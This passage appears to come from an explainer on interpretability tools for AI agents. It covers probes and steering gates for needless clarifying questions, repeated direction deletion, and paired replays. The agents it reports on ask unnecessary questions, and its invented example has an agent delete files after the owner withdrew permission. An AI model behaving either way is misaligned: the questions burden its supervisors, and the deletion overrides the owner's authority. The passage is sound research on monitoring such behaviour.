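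A second probe scored whether the request was ambiguous. In four models, the score was on the "clear" side even when the agent then asked a question. Setting the score to "clearly unambiguous" removed at most 1 of 74 questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma, and setting it to "ambiguous" caused almost no new ones. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that these agents represent the request as clear and ask anyway. Phi-4's scores were much closer to the boundary when it asked needless questions, so those questions may reflect real uncertainty.

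The two probes were useful as a gate, unlike the mathematics gate, which did worse than random skipping. When the system steered only if the request looked clear and the agent was about to ask a question, Qwen's failures fell from 86–95 per 200 episodes to 16–24. Telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made things worse. On Gemma, the same gate reduced the supervisor's workload by 89 percent when the system steered along the style direction and by 63 percent when it steered along the probe's own direction.

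An earlier failure in the same project had a cause outside the model. In 45 to 67 percent of episodes, three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer, and asked again. When the researchers added the agent's previous question to the prompt, the problem disappeared in both models they retested. An engineer would not have learned from any score based on the model's activations that the prompt was missing that question.

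### Why removing one direction settles little

The conclusion that the agents ignore what they know about ambiguity rests on changing one direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examines the similar and more common test of deleting one. As in the earlier example with invented entities, suppose an activation stores the same information twice, with y equal to 1 for an ambiguous request and 0 for a clear one:

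h = (y, y)

Deleting the first number leaves (0, y), so a probe that relied on the first number fails. But a new probe trained on the edited activations is always right, because the second number still contains y.

If behavior doesn't change, the later layers may be using the other copy. A large effect shows that the later layers depend on that particular number, which is what matters for a trigger score, but the model may still have other access to y.

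Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one deletion, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

A better test is to delete directions repeatedly. The experimenter trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenter then removes all those directions at once while the model runs, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On two tasks, this removed 78 to 98 percent of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting a single direction had removed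 at most 4.9 percent, and deleting the random directions removed at most 3.9 percent.

The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so information may survive in another form. In one run, no linear probe could find the answer after 23 deletions, yet the model still solved the task. Removing many directions also causes damage of its own. The bracket task reached the limit of 100 deletions out of 128 directions, so Jiang compared the results after 32. At that point, the transformer had lost 83 percent with the probes' directions removed and 4 percent with random ones removed. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 deletions.

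Zavattari and colleagues could apply this test to ambiguity. Their conclusion would be much stronger if needless questions were just as common after they removed every direction that encodes ambiguity.

### Replaying one output

Most of these results are rates over many prompts, while a highlight refers to a single output. The over-asking study comes closest to explaining single outputs, because its models were deterministic and each edited episode had a known original. On Qwen, moving the score to an ordinary level changed the decision in 15 of 74 episodes. The high score therefore affected whether the agent asked its question in those 15 episodes but not in the other 59, at least not through that direction alone. Someone looking at the display could not tell the two groups apart, because the agent asked its question in both.

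Most deployed models choose tokens with some randomness, so one changed replay isn't enough. The "Okay" and "Alright" example shows how much a trivial difference in wording can matter. A paired replay, like the one suggested for the Assistant Axis, would restore the exact context just before the action and run it many times, with and without the high score. Both versions would use the same random numbers, so that they differ only once the edit changes a choice. Suppose an agent deleted files after the owner had withdrawn permission, and 100 replays of each kind gave these results (invented figures):

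| Replay | Runs that delete the files |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80 |
| Score set to its average in runs that left the files alone | 30 |
| Activation moved equally far in a random direction | 77 |

Here the score explains much of this deletion, since setting it to an ordinary value would have prevented the deletion in about half of the runs and an equally large random change would not. If the second row were 78, the score might be only a symptom, or the model might hold another copy of the same information. The experimenter would then have to repeat the test after removing every direction from which that information can be read. The edit should end before the agent writes the command, so that it can't work just by making the word "delete" less likely.

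A replay can also change the facts. *The Agent Knew* (2026) places an agent in pairs of simulated worlds with the same task, tools and random seed. One fact differs between the worlds and determines whether the same action is authorized. In the file example, the owner would confirm permission in only one world. If the score is equally high in both worlds, it is detecting an upcoming deletion, not an upcoming violation, even if resetting it prevents both the deletion and the violation.
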